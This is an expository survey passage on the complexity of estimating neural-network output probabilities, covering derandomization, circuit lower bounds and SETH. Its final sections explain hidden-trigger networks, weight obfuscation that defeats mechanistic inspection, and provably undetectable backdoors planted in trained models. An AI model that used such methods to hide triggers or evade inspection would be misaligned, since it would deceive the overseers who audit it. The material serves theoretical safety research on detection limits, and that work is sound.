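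OpenAI removed the assumption for algorithms with memory proportional to log n in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that randomness never reduces the memory such algorithms need by more than a constant factor, and a Lean version followed. The theorem saves memory but adds little for CAPP, because a polynomial-time algorithm could already compute such a program's acceptance probability exactly by tracking the probability of each state from one step to the next. For general circuits, prBPP = prP remains unproved as of December 2026. In a post that month on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by a person or a machine, because theorists have no good way to show that every efficient algorithm fails at a task.

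### One list for every network

Polynomial time is too loose a standard for competing with sampling, because an estimator that takes the square of sampling's time would meet it and still be useless in practice. Leonard Adleman's 1978 argument shows how many inputs a fixed list needs to match sampling on every network of a given size.

Let |θ| be the number of bits in a network's weights. For a given architecture with outputs between 0 and 1, there are at most 2^|θ| different networks. On a random list of N inputs, each network's average is wrong by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). The chance that the list fails for at least one network is at most the sum of these probabilities,

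2^|θ| · 2 exp(−2Nε²),

which is below 1 when

N > (|θ| + 1) ln 2/(2ε²).

Some list of this length therefore works for every network at once, and its length is of order |θ|/ε².

The weights of the 256-unit MLP in Wu and colleagues' experiments take up about 5.2 million bits, at 16 bits per weight. If the network's output is clipped to between 0 and 1, a single list of about 18 billion inputs is enough to estimate the average output to within 0.01 for every setting of the weights. Sampling needs only 18,400 runs to reach that accuracy on one network with 95% probability.

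Finding a good list is easy with random bits. With about 69,000 inputs added to the 18 billion, a randomly drawn list has a one-in-a-million chance of failing for at least one network. Someone could draw the list once and use it forever. Proving that a particular list works is much harder, because a direct check would have to go through all 2^|θ| networks.

Some of the growth with |θ| is unavoidable for a fixed list. For n-bit inputs, the network that outputs 0 on q chosen inputs needs about qn bits of weights, so a list that works for every network must have at least about |θ|/n inputs.

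### How much slower than sampling?

A generator produces its list explicitly, but the classical constructions are very slow. Chen notes that if sampling takes T steps, they take at least T^8, even under very strong assumptions. In 2020, Doron, Moshkovitz, Oh and Zuckerman reduced this to slightly more than T² under a different assumption.

Chen and Tell's method takes about |θ|·T^(1+ε) steps, where ε can be any positive constant, or about |θ|^(1+ε)·T steps when T is polynomial. They assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. They also assume that some problem solvable in time 2^(kℓ) on inputs of length ℓ, where k is a sufficiently large constant, cannot be solved noticeably faster, even with almost 2^ℓ bits of advice that depend only on ℓ.

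The improvement comes from a counting argument like Adleman's. A circuit that takes T steps to run on all its samples may be describable in only |θ| bits, so the generator has to fool about 2^|θ| tests instead of every circuit of size T. That reduces the number of seeds to about |θ|. To limit the computation per seed, Chen and Tell combine two generators. The first uses Nisan and Wigderson's construction to produce a short pseudorandom string, and the second, a fast cryptographic generator, stretches it to the full length.

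The table applies these formulas to 10,000 runs of the 256-unit MLP, which take T = 6.6 billion multiplications and additions. It leaves out constant factors and small increases in the exponents.

| Method | Number of steps | For the 256-unit MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | T | 7 × 10^9 |
| Chen and Tell | \|θ\|·T | 3 × 10^16 |
| Doron and colleagues | T² | 4 × 10^19 |
| Classical generators | T^8 or more | 4 × 10^78 or more |

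The factor of |θ| may be close to the best possible in the worst case. Chen and Tell give evidence for this by extending an argument by Ryan Williams. Their argument uses the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with v variables. Its simplest version works as follows.

We split the formula's v variables into two halves, each with n = 2^(v/2) possible settings. Let Q(j) be the number of settings of the second half that satisfy the formula when the first half has its j-th setting. The total count is then the sum of Q(j) over all j. If we replace the formula's gates with additions and multiplications, Q becomes a polynomial over a large finite field. For formulas of moderate size, its degree is roughly n. Someone who knows Q can write down its coefficients as a proof of the total count.

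A randomized algorithm can check a claimed polynomial H by comparing it with Q at one random point. This takes about n steps, because Q at a single point is a sum over the n settings of the second half. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points, so a false proof almost always fails if the field is large enough. For v = 60, the proof has about a billion coefficients and the check takes about a billion steps, up to factors that depend on the formula's size, while trying every assignment would take about 10^18 steps.

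Deciding whether the check succeeds is a CAPP problem for a circuit of size about n, which sampling solves with a single run. If a deterministic algorithm could solve it in n^(2−ε) steps, exact counts would have proofs that a deterministic algorithm could check in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps. Chen and Tell assume that no such proofs exist. Under that assumption, removing randomness must slow the computation by a factor of at least n^(1−ε) in the worst case, for every ε above zero. They prove the same slowdown for randomized algorithms whose running time is any fixed polynomial.

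Chen states this assumption in two forms, one for k-SAT, in which each constraint involves at most k variables, and one for general formulas of size up to 2^(o(v)). The detailed proof of the lower bound starts from the k-SAT form, which OpenAI's counting algorithm has refuted. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm counts k-SAT solutions deterministically in subexponential time. The algorithm does not work for general formulas, and the argument above needs only the general form, so the evidence still stands. However, the refutation is a reason to trust such assumptions less.

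If the assumption holds, no deterministic estimator can match sampling's running time on every network, even with access to the weights. This limit doesn't apply to randomized estimators. ARC's conjectures also allow an extra factor in the running time when an explanation has to be verifiable.

### When errors only have to be hard to find

The extra factor comes from requiring success on every network. For any fixed distribution of networks, a random list of N inputs gives an error above ε on an expected fraction of at most 2 exp(−2Nε²) of the networks, so some fixed list fails on at most that fraction. A fixed list of 18,400 inputs, the same number of runs that sampling needs, is therefore enough for an error of at most 0.01 on 95% of the networks, however many weights they have.

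Chen and Tell prove a similar result for explicit algorithms. Under assumptions like those for their worst-case method, a deterministic algorithm can replace a randomized one that takes polynomial time T, and is slower by a factor of only n^ε, where n is the length of the input. The deterministic algorithm still makes mistakes on some inputs, but any procedure that generates inputs in time T has only a negligible probability of finding one. Computing the list of network inputs takes slightly longer than T, so such a procedure doesn't have time to compute it and then construct a network that outputs 0 on every input in the list.

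An adversary with more time could do that, so stronger protection requires a list that depends on the network. Under further assumptions, Chen and Tell reduce the factor to n^(o(1)), which is smaller than any fixed power of n, even when the adversary's running time can be any polynomial in T. They also prove that no ordinary pseudorandom generator can achieve this.

A practical analogue is to hash the weights, use the result to seed a cryptographic random-number generator, and average the network's outputs on the inputs the generator produces. If the hash behaves like a random function, then with 281,000 inputs the chance that the error exceeds 0.01 is less than 2^(−80) for each network. An adversary would have to try about 10^24 networks to find one on which the method fails. The method takes about 15 times as many runs as sampling needs for 95% confidence, while a fixed list of inputs that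 works on every network takes a million times as many.

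## Why is it hard to prove that reading the weights helps?

A proof that a deterministic estimator works on every circuit would also establish a lower bound on circuit size that theorists have tried and failed to prove for decades. This is true even if the estimator is only slightly faster than trying every input. Ryan Williams discovered the link in 2010, and it extends to the threshold circuits that correspond to neural networks.

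### From a faster algorithm to a lower bound

The lower bound concerns NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The proofs themselves may be exponentially long. Theorists believe that some problems in NEXP need circuits of more than polynomial size, but nobody has proved it. Williams showed that it would follow from a deterministic algorithm for CAPP, the problem of estimating acceptance probabilities to within a fixed additive error. Tell (2021), in *How to Find Water in the Ocean*, gives the required running time, for polynomial-size circuits with n inputs, as

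2^n/n^(ω(1)),

where n^(ω(1)) stands for a function that grows faster than every fixed power of n. One such function is n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,000, dividing by it reduces 10^301 steps to about 10^271.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that such an algorithm exists and that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. By a theorem known as the time hierarchy, there is a problem whose proofs take 2^n steps to check, and for which no other kind of proof is noticeably faster to check. But the following procedure would be faster:

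1. Write the 2^n-step check for an input x as a 3-SAT formula. The formula has about 2^n constraints, up to a polynomial factor, but they follow a regular pattern, so a small circuit can print the i-th constraint when given i.
2. Guess a small circuit W that outputs the value of the j-th variable when given j. W serves as a compressed proof.
3. Build a circuit D that takes i as input, prints the i-th constraint, uses W to look up its three variables, and outputs 1 if the constraint fails.
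4. Use the fast algorithm to confirm that D never outputs 1.

The number of input bits to D is n plus a small multiple of log n, so trying every combination of their values takes 2^n steps times a polynomial in n. That running time is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem. If a method reduces it by more than every polynomial factor, step 4 runs faster than the theorem allows.

Step 2 works only if a compressed proof exists. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson proved in 2002 that if every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, then every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-size circuit can describe. In Step 4, D might output 1 on only one input, and an estimate of its acceptance probability would miss that input. Williams's argument therefore uses a probabilistically checkable proof, which rewrites the formula so that, when the right answer for x is "no", every assignment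 violates at least a fixed fraction of the constraints. D's acceptance probability is then either zero or at least that fraction, and CAPP can distinguish the two.

Sampling could also carry out step 4 in polynomial time, but the procedure would then be a randomized way of checking proofs, and no known theorem rules out such a procedure for NEXP. The link therefore applies only to deterministic estimators. It still holds if the estimator is given a helpful string along with the circuit, as long as no string can make it accept a wrong answer, because the procedure can guess that string together with W.

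Williams used the link to prove a new lower bound. He found a satisfiability algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search for constant-depth circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that test whether the number of ones in their input is divisible by a fixed m. It follows that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-size circuits of this kind. Oliveira knew of no other proof when writing the survey *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (2018), which also covers similar theorems for algorithms that learn a circuit's function from queries or compress its truth table.

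### Hard to prove, but probably true

Williams's theorem shows that a fast deterministic algorithm for CAPP would imply that NEXP needs large circuits. Most theorists believe that NEXP does need large circuits, so the theorem is not evidence against fast deterministic estimators. It shows only that proving such an algorithm correct is at least as hard as proving the circuit lower bound. An NP-hardness result, by contrast, leads most theorists to conclude that no fast algorithm exists, because one would imply P = NP, which they believe is false.

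A suitable algorithm may already exist. Anyone can run Nisan and Wigderson's generator with a function that seems hard and average a circuit's outputs over all the seeds. This average may well be accurate for every circuit of a given size, but nobody can prove it.

Lower bounds are hard to prove. As Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, a proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among other things, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) reports that the best known lower bound on the size of general circuits was still only linear, even for problems that an algorithm with an NP oracle can solve in time 2^(O(n)).

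*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis improved on this through the same link between algorithms and lower bounds. A circuit with n input bits and s gates becomes a 3-SAT formula with about n + s variables, which OpenAI's algorithm solves in time 2^(O(s/√log s)) when s is at least n. This is faster than trying all 2^n inputs if s is below a small constant times n√log n. Some problem of this kind therefore needs at least that many gates, for infinitely many n. The gain over a linear bound is tiny, since √log₂ n is only 10 when n = 2^100.

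In November 2026 OpenAI proved another superlinear bound, this time for deciding whether a list contains a repeated entry. The proof is about tensor networks, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation from Boolean circuits. Researchers are still far from proving a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

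### Weaker and stronger versions

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson had already proved a link of this kind in a 2002 paper, but their result needs a much faster algorithm than Williams's theorem, which requires only a slight saving over 2^n. They showed that NEXP needs large circuits if a deterministic algorithm running in subexponential time can replace the randomized algorithm that checks a proof. A CAPP algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero would be enough.

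The lemma about compressed proofs relies on Nisan and Wigderson's generator. Suppose that NEXP has polynomial-size circuits but that, for some problem in NEXP, infinitely many "yes" inputs have only incompressible proofs. An algorithm given one of these inputs as advice can guess a proof and check it. The proof, read as a truth table, describes a function that no small circuit computes. The generator uses this function to remove the randomness from algorithms that check proofs. If NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, every problem solvable in exponential time has proofs that a randomized algorithm can check, so all these problems would have circuits of one fixed polynomial size. This is a contradiction, because for every fixed polynomial some problem solvable in exponential time needs larger circuits.

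Cody Murray and Williams proved in 2018 that a larger saving in running time would give lower bounds for NP itself. If, for some ε > 0, a deterministic algorithm solves CAPP in time 2^((1−ε)n) on circuits with up to 2^(εn) gates, then for every k, some problem in NP has no circuits of size n^k. Their main step was to prove a version of the lemma about compressed proofs that applies to classes much smaller than NEXP.

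### Algebraic circuits

In 2004 Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved a similar theorem about polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial. For a squaring network with Gaussian inputs, this is the same as deciding whether the expected square of the output is zero. Testing a random point is fast, but the best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time.

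The theorem is that a subexponential deterministic algorithm for identity testing would imply at least one of two lower bounds: NEXP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, or the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits. The proof supposes that both are false. Every problem in NEXP then reduces to computing permanents, and small algebraic circuits C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ compute the permanents of matrices of each size up to n. A procedure can guess these circuits and check the equations

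Cₘ(X) = Σⱼ x₁ⱼ·Cₘ₋₁(X without row 1 and column j),

which expand a permanent along its first row. If C₁ is correct, the equations guarantee that C₂ is correct, then C₃, and so on. Each equation is an identity between polynomials, so the assumed algorithm can check it. Every problem in NEXP would then have proofs that a deterministic algorithm could check in subexponential time, which the time hierarchy rules out.

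The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 established the lower bound for the permanent, which is one of the theorem's two alternative conclusions. A fast deterministic identity test would therefore no longer imply anything new about Boolean circuits by this route, so the barrier to finding one is weaker. The main theorem of Chukhin and colleagues, published the same month, is affected in the same way. It shows, without assuming any algorithm, that either some problem in NEXP needs Boolean circuits of almost the largest possible size or a version of VP ≠ VNP holds, and the second alternative is now known to be true.

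Chukhin and colleagues also show that even a small speedup would imply a lower bound when the coefficients come from a fixed finite field. For circuits of size s that compute polynomials of fixed degree d in t variables, their deterministic test takes on the order of s·t^(d−1) steps. Reducing this by a factor of t^ε would imply that either the same Boolean lower bound holds or an explicit polynomial needs algebraic circuits with more than t^(1+ε/2) gates.

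### Threshold circuits

A threshold circuit of constant depth is an MLP with a fixed number of layers, a step function in place of ReLU, and bits as inputs. ReLU networks can imitate these circuits. If S is a weighted sum of bits with integer weights and t is an integer threshold, then

ReLU(S − t + 1) − ReLU(S − t)

is 1 when S is at least t and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU units can replace each gate. A deterministic estimator for ReLU networks with d hidden layers is therefore also an estimator for threshold circuits of depth d. If it saved more than a polynomial factor over exhaustive search at every constant depth and polynomial size, some problem in NEXP would have no polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth.

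Oliveira points out that, as far as anyone knew, even depth-two threshold circuits might be able to compute everything in NEXP if their gates can have arbitrary weights. There is no known report of anyone settling the question for constant-depth threshold circuits in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science and related fields as of 7 October, includes no such theorem.

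Lower bounds for threshold circuits are also hard to prove by the usual methods. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that most of these methods implicitly provide a fast test that distinguishes the truth table of any function with small circuits from a random table. If certain problems in number theory are as hard as many researchers believe, threshold circuits of depth four can compute functions whose truth tables no such test can distinguish from random ones. Oliveira notes that Williams's method avoids this obstacle, so better algorithms for analysing networks are one of the few promising routes to the lower bounds.

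The table lists what deterministic algorithms can provably do for threshold circuits on n random bits. Satisfiability means deciding whether the circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. Estimates have a fixed additive error.

| Circuit | Problem | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold gate | Estimation | Polynomial |
| AND of m threshold gates | Estimation | n^(polylog m) |
| Depth 2, at most cn wires | Satisfiability | 2^((1−s)n), where s > 0 depends on c |
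| Depth 2, at most n^(2−δ) gates in the first layer | Satisfiability | 2^(n−n^ε), where ε > 0 depends on δ |
| Depth d, at most n^(1+δ) wires, where δ = 2^(−O(d)) | Estimation | 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) |
| Constant depth, any polynomial size | Either | No general saving known |

A single threshold gate accepts the inputs in a half-space. The knapsack algorithm of Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda estimates the gate's acceptance probability even to a small relative error. For additive error, it is enough to use inputs chosen without looking at the weights, provided any k bits are independent, where k depends only on the error. If many weights are of similar size, the weighted sum is close to Gaussian, which can be proved using only averages of products of a few bits at a time. If a few weights dominate, the corresponding bits are exactly random. Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Li-Yang Tan built a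 generator that also chooses inputs without using the weights, for an AND of m threshold gates, which accepts the inputs in a polytope.

For deeper circuits, the main technique is to fix most of the inputs at random. If a gate takes the majority of 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and all but 10 are fixed at random, the sum of the fixed inputs has a standard deviation of about 100. The free inputs can change the total by at most 10, so the gate's output is undecided only about 8% of the time. When the circuit has few wires, an algorithm can also fix the remaining inputs of the undecided gates, which removes a whole layer, and then repeat this for the next layer. With too many wires, it would run out of free inputs before reaching the last layer.

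Pooya Hatami, William Hoza, Avishay Tal and Roei Tell constructed the generator behind the table's estimate for sparse circuits of depth d. It handles circuits with n^(1+δ) wires, or n^δ per input, where δ shrinks exponentially with d. Its parameters match the best lower bounds known for these circuits at the time, so handling noticeably more wires would have given a new lower bound. Neural networks are far denser. For example, the 256-unit MLP in Wu and colleagues' experiments has 1,280 weights per input.

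### Circuits with few exceptions

CAPP might be easier for circuits that give the same output on almost every input. Goldreich and Wigderson introduced this problem, called quantified derandomization, in *On Derandomizing Algorithms that Err Extremely Rarely* (2016). The algorithm receives a circuit with n input bits, is promised that the circuit gives the same output on all but at most B of the 2^n possible inputs, and has to find that output. Setting B = 2^n/3 gives a standard form of CAPP.

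A catastrophe detector that almost never outputs 1 is a circuit of this kind, but quantified derandomization does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It shows only that the detector usually outputs 0, which a single random run also shows with near certainty. It does not show whether the probability of a 1 is 10^(−9) or 10^(−90). It is relevant because even this much easier task is hard to solve provably without random bits.

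Suppose a circuit with n input bits gives the same output on all but at most B inputs. The obvious way to find that output is to run the circuit on any 2B + 1 inputs and take the majority. Tell shows that, for general circuits of polynomial size and any B, an algorithm that took only B/(log B)^(ω(1)) steps would imply that some problems in NEXP need circuits of more than polynomial size. With the theorem of Murray and Williams, an algorithm that handled n^100 exceptions in n^99 steps would give circuit lower bounds for NP. For n = 10,000, n^100 exceptions are about 10^(−2610) of all inputs.

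Rare exceptions don't make the problem easier for general circuits because we can build a new circuit that makes fewer errors than the original. Suppose a circuit C gives the wrong output on a third of its inputs. The new circuit takes a longer input, uses it to generate many inputs for C, and outputs the majority answer. With a good method of generating the inputs for C, the majority is wrong for only a tiny fraction of the longer inputs. Solving the problem for the new circuit then solves it for C. But the new circuit is more complicated than C, so this reduction may not be possible within a restricted class of circuits.

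Restricted classes of circuits therefore allow progress. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs and at most 2^50 exceptions. If we fix any 40 inputs, the other 60 still have 2^60 settings, and fewer than 0.1% of these can be exceptions. If the circuit is constant on all 2^60 settings, that constant value must be the common output. Goldreich and Wigderson applied this idea to constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. They choose the fixed inputs and their values with so few random bits that a deterministic algorithm can try every possibility. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time when B is at most 2^(n^c), for any constant c below 1.

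Adding parity gates, which test whether the number of ones is odd, makes the problem much harder. Goldreich and Wigderson prove that handling 2^(n^c) exceptions for these circuits, even for a very small c > 0, would give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an accepted input for any such circuit that accepts most of its inputs. This works because circuits with parity gates can carry out the error reduction without leaving the class.

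For several other classes, the best algorithms are just short of a breakthrough. The table lists the parameters from Tell's survey, where ε is between 0 and 1 and δ is any positive constant. A formula is a circuit where each gate's output feeds only one other gate.

| Circuits | Solved without assumptions | Would give a major result |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates, depth d, polynomial size | B = 2^(n/log^(d−2) n) | B = 2^(n/log^(d−14) n) |
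| Threshold gates, depth d, B = 2^(n^(1−1.61^(−d))) | n^(1+60^(−d)) wires | n^(1+1.61^(−d)) wires |
| Formulas, B = 2^(n^ε) | Size about n^(2−2ε) | Size n^(2−ε+δ) |

For threshold circuits, the breakthrough would be a proof that NEXP has problems that no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can solve. With a million inputs and depth 10, the formulas in the table give about 1.00 million wires for the solved case and 1.13 million for the case that would imply this breakthrough. The theorems describe growth rates, so these figures only illustrate how close the exponents are. An algorithm for the larger case would be enough even if its running time were as slow as 2^(n^(o(1))).

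Tell offers an explanation for these near misses. The known algorithms choose which inputs to fix without using the details of the particular circuit, and the known reductions generate inputs in a way that works for every circuit. Tell proves that when the two techniques are used this way, the reduction always leaves more exceptions than the algorithm can handle. Closing the gap with these techniques would require at least one of them to use the gates and weights of the circuit in question.

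## How much speed-up is possible on an arbitrary network?

If certain problems are as hard as theorists believe, no estimator can reach high accuracy with little compute on every network, even by reading the weights. For variance-normalised error, the compute that sampling needs grows with accuracy at essentially the slowest rate possible in the worst case. For additive error, slower growth may still be possible. The known limits also don't rule out savings that depend on the network's size.

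### Using an estimator to decide satisfiability

The circuit form of the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is about deciding whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1. Trying every input takes 2^n runs. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can solve the problem in time 2^((1−d)n) for any constant d above zero, up to factors polynomial in the circuit's size. Since estimators may use random bits, the hypothesis has to cover randomized algorithms too.

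Suppose that an estimator guarantees an additive error of at most ε in time

poly(size)/ε^c.

Sampling has c = 2. To decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1, we convert it into a ReLU network and run the estimator with ε = 2^(−n)/3. If the circuit never outputs 1, the estimate is at most 2^(−n)/3. If it outputs 1 on at least one input, its average output is at least 2^(−n), so the estimate is at least 2·2^(−n)/3. We can therefore tell the two cases apart in time poly(size)·3^c·2^(cn), which would contradict SETH if c were below 1.

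This argument cannot give a limit above 1, because it only requires the estimator to distinguish p = 0 from p ≥ 2^(−n), which sampling can do with about 2^n runs. Kothari and O'Donnell (2022) point out in *Mean estimation when you have the source code* that, in general, distinguishing p ≥ ε from p ≤ ε/2 takes on the order of 1/ε samples, while estimating any p to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.0001, the first task takes tens of thousands of runs and the second takes about a hundred million.

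### Between exponents 1 and 2

The table compares running times for a circuit with n inputs, leaving out constant and polynomial factors. For an error of 2^(−a·n), the last column comes from applying the same argument to a circuit that depends on only a·n of its inputs.

| Additive error | Sampling | Trying every input | Minimum under SETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−n/4) | 2^(n/2) | 2^n | 2^(n/4) |
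| 2^(−n/2) | 2^n | 2^n | 2^(n/2) |
| 2^(−3n/4) | 2^(3n/2) | 2^n | 2^(3n/4) |
| 2^(−n) | 2^(2n) | 2^n | 2^n |

At an error of 2^(−n), exhaustive search already achieves exponent 1. The gap between known methods and the SETH lower bound is widest at an error of 2^(−n/2), where sampling and exhaustive search take equally long. With 100 inputs, both take about 10^30 runs, while the lower bound is only about 10^15 steps. An estimator with an exponent below 2 would have to count the accepted inputs to within about 2^(n/2) in noticeably less than 2^n time, even for circuits that accept about half of their inputs. There appears to be no known algorithm that does this for general circuits, and no known proof that SETH rules one out.

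In *Fine-grained quantum computational supremacy*, Morimae and Tamaki (2019) make a related conjecture that even checking a proof that a circuit does not accept exactly half of its inputs takes about 2^n steps. They note that the only known way to decide whether a circuit accepts exactly half is to count all the accepted inputs. But this conjecture also leads to exponent 1, because p can differ from one half by as little as 2^(−n), and an estimator needs an error below 2^(−n) to detect the difference.

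Quantum computers achieve exponent 1 through amplitude estimation, and Kothari and O'Donnell's version works for any real-valued output, even when σ is unknown. A proof that ordinary computers cannot get below exponent 2 would therefore have to start from a problem that quantum computers solve in roughly the square root of the classical time. Satisfiability may be such a problem, since Grover's method solves it in about 2^(n/2) runs. A better reduction from satisfiability could therefore still exist.

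### Error measured against the variance

When error is measured relative to the output's variance, σ², SETH gives a limit that matches sampling. Sampling uses 1/ε² runs to achieve an average squared error of at most ε²σ² on every network.

If a circuit accepts no inputs, its variance is zero, so the estimator must return exactly zero. If it accepts at least one, then p ≥ 2^(−n) and σ² ≤ p. Setting ε = 2^(−n/2)/2 gives

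average squared error ≤ ε²σ² ≤ 2^(−n)·p/4 ≤ p²/4.

Returning zero would give a squared error of p², so by Markov's inequality the estimator returns zero with probability at most 1/4. A nonzero answer proves that the circuit accepts some input, and repeating the estimate makes it very unlikely that every answer is zero when such an input exists.

Here 1/ε² equals 4·2^n. An estimator that ran in time (1/ε²)^(1−d), up to factors polynomial in the network's size, would decide satisfiability in about 2^((1−d)n) steps and contradict SETH. With 40 inputs, ε is about one in two million and sampling takes 4.4 trillion runs. If the network accepts only one input, sampling misses it about 2% of the time.

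The proof may seem to exploit a technicality, the demand for a perfect answer when the variance is zero. In fact it still works, with slightly different constants, if the estimator may have a squared error of up to ε²·2^(−n) on such circuits. A larger allowance does weaken the limit. If the allowance is ε²·2^(−tn), for t between 0 and 1, the same calculation excludes running times of 1/ε^c only for

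c < 2/(2 − t).

At t = 0 the allowance is ε², which is ordinary additive error. The limit is 1 at t = 0, 4/3 at t = 1/2, and 2 at t = 1. SETH therefore shows that sampling is nearly optimal only when the estimator must be extremely accurate on networks whose output is almost constant.

### What SETH leaves open

Both limits ignore factors polynomial in the size of the network, so they constrain an estimator only when 1/ε is larger than any such factor. For the 256-unit MLP in Wu and colleagues' experiments, SETH does not rule out an estimator that matches the accuracy of 10,000 samples in the time it takes to run the network once.

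Some savings of this kind apply to sampling itself. Running a layer of n units on n inputs at once means multiplying two n × n matrices. The obvious method takes n³ multiplications, but Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes about n^2.81. His method reduces the time per sample without changing the number of samples.

The original form of SETH, which concerns k-SAT, is false. Computational Complexity explains that OpenAI's algorithm refutes both it and the exponential time hypothesis. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an 18-page elementary proof. According to Szeider, every lower bound that assumed either hypothesis has lost its support, although the bounds may still be true.

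The circuit form used to follow from the k-SAT form, because every k-SAT formula is also a circuit. It is now a separate assumption with no known refutation. Morimae and Tamaki had already advised using polynomial-size circuits instead of formulas, because an assumption about the most general case is the safest.

The refutation does show that some circuits are easier than exhaustive search suggests. If the number of gates is proportional to the number of inputs n, OpenAI's algorithm computes the exact acceptance probability in time 2^(o(n)), so neither limit applies to such circuits. The 256-unit MLP is far too dense to be one of them.

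### A network with a hidden trigger

SETH implies that every fast estimator fails on some networks, but not which ones. A simple method from cryptography generates hard networks at random.

The recipe uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a k-bit seed to 2k bits. Unlike the generators for derandomization, it has to be quick to compute and still fool tests that run for much longer than G does. For a fixed string y of 2k bits, the hidden-trigger network takes a k-bit input x and outputs 1 exactly when G(x) = y. ReLU units can compute G, and a last unit

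ReLU(1 − d(G(x), y))

compares the result with y, where d again counts differing positions. The weights of the last unit display y openly, but they do not show which input produces it.

There are two ways to choose y:

- Pick a random seed s and set y = G(s). The input s is then a trigger, and p is at least 2^(−k).
- Pick all 2k bits of y at random. G has at most 2^k different outputs among 2^(2k) strings, so p is zero except with probability at most 2^(−k).

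An estimator that could distinguish p = 0 from p ≥ 2^(−k) on these networks would also distinguish G's outputs from random strings. If G is exponentially secure, no algorithm running for far fewer than 2^k steps can do this noticeably better than guessing. The estimator therefore needs about 2^k steps. Sampling needs about as many, because it finds the trigger only by chance. For k = 128, a computer trying 10^18 inputs per second would need about ten trillion years to try all 2^128.

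This limit holds for networks drawn from a distribution that anyone can sample from quickly, so it needs a stronger assumption than SETH. An algorithm that decided satisfiability in 2^((1−d)k) steps would break G, because it could check whether some seed produces y. Nobody knows how to prove the converse, that SETH implies such a generator exists. If one-way functions exist, G can be made secure against polynomial-time attacks, but this shows only that no polynomial-time estimator can tell the two kinds of network apart.

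The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis also restricts the choice of G. If each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, the condition G(x) = y is a set of small constraints on k variables, and the new algorithm solves it in 2^(o(k)) steps. The same applies if the number of gates in G's circuit is proportional to k. The number of gates in an exponentially secure generator must therefore grow faster than k. A quantum computer needs only about 2^(k/2) runs to find the trigger, or about 2 × 10^19 for k = 128.

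Hidden triggers don't prevent estimates with small additive error. An estimator that returned zero for all these networks would typically be off by only about 2^(−k). Hidden triggers do make it hard to tell an impossible event from a very rare one, which ARC's catastrophe detector would have to do. Whoever planted the trigger can settle that question immediately by revealing s.

### Obfuscated networks

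The last unit of a hidden-trigger network at least reveals that the network checks for a particular string, but obfuscation could hide even that. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that rewrites a circuit without changing its output on any input. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

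If the obfuscator is secure, a polynomial-time estimator must give practically the same distribution of answers on the obfuscated versions of any two networks of the same size that compute the same function, so it gains nothing from how the designer originally laid out the computation. For example, the original weights of the detector with three independent conditions may keep the conditions in separate groups of units, so that an estimator can multiply three probabilities to get 10^(−18). Another network of the same size might compute the same function without this separation, and after obfuscation the estimator could not tell which of the two it had.

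This does not reduce every estimator to a black-box method. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs reveal more than their input-output behaviour, however they are rewritten. An estimator may also extract something useful from any program that computes the function.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites worst-case obfuscation as one reason the insides of AI models have resisted theoretical analysis. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC goes further and writes that if an adversary could obfuscate the weights, there would be no hope of the usual mechanistic methods working on every network. ARC intends to avoid the problem by monitoring training and noting each piece of structure as it appears. These obfuscation results assume that somebody deliberately hides the structure,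 and they do not show that ordinary training hides it.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its output only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. According to Christiano and colleagues' summary, a slight change to any input can activate the backdoor.

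In one version of the backdoor, black-box methods cannot efficiently find any input where the original and altered models differ. This version assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. In another, even defenders who can read all the weights cannot tell the altered model from the original. The proof for this second version covers specific kinds of model with one hidden layer of random features. For one of these, it assumes that a noisy form of linear equations is hard to solve. For random ReLU features, it assumes that a sparse pattern is hard to detect in noisy data.

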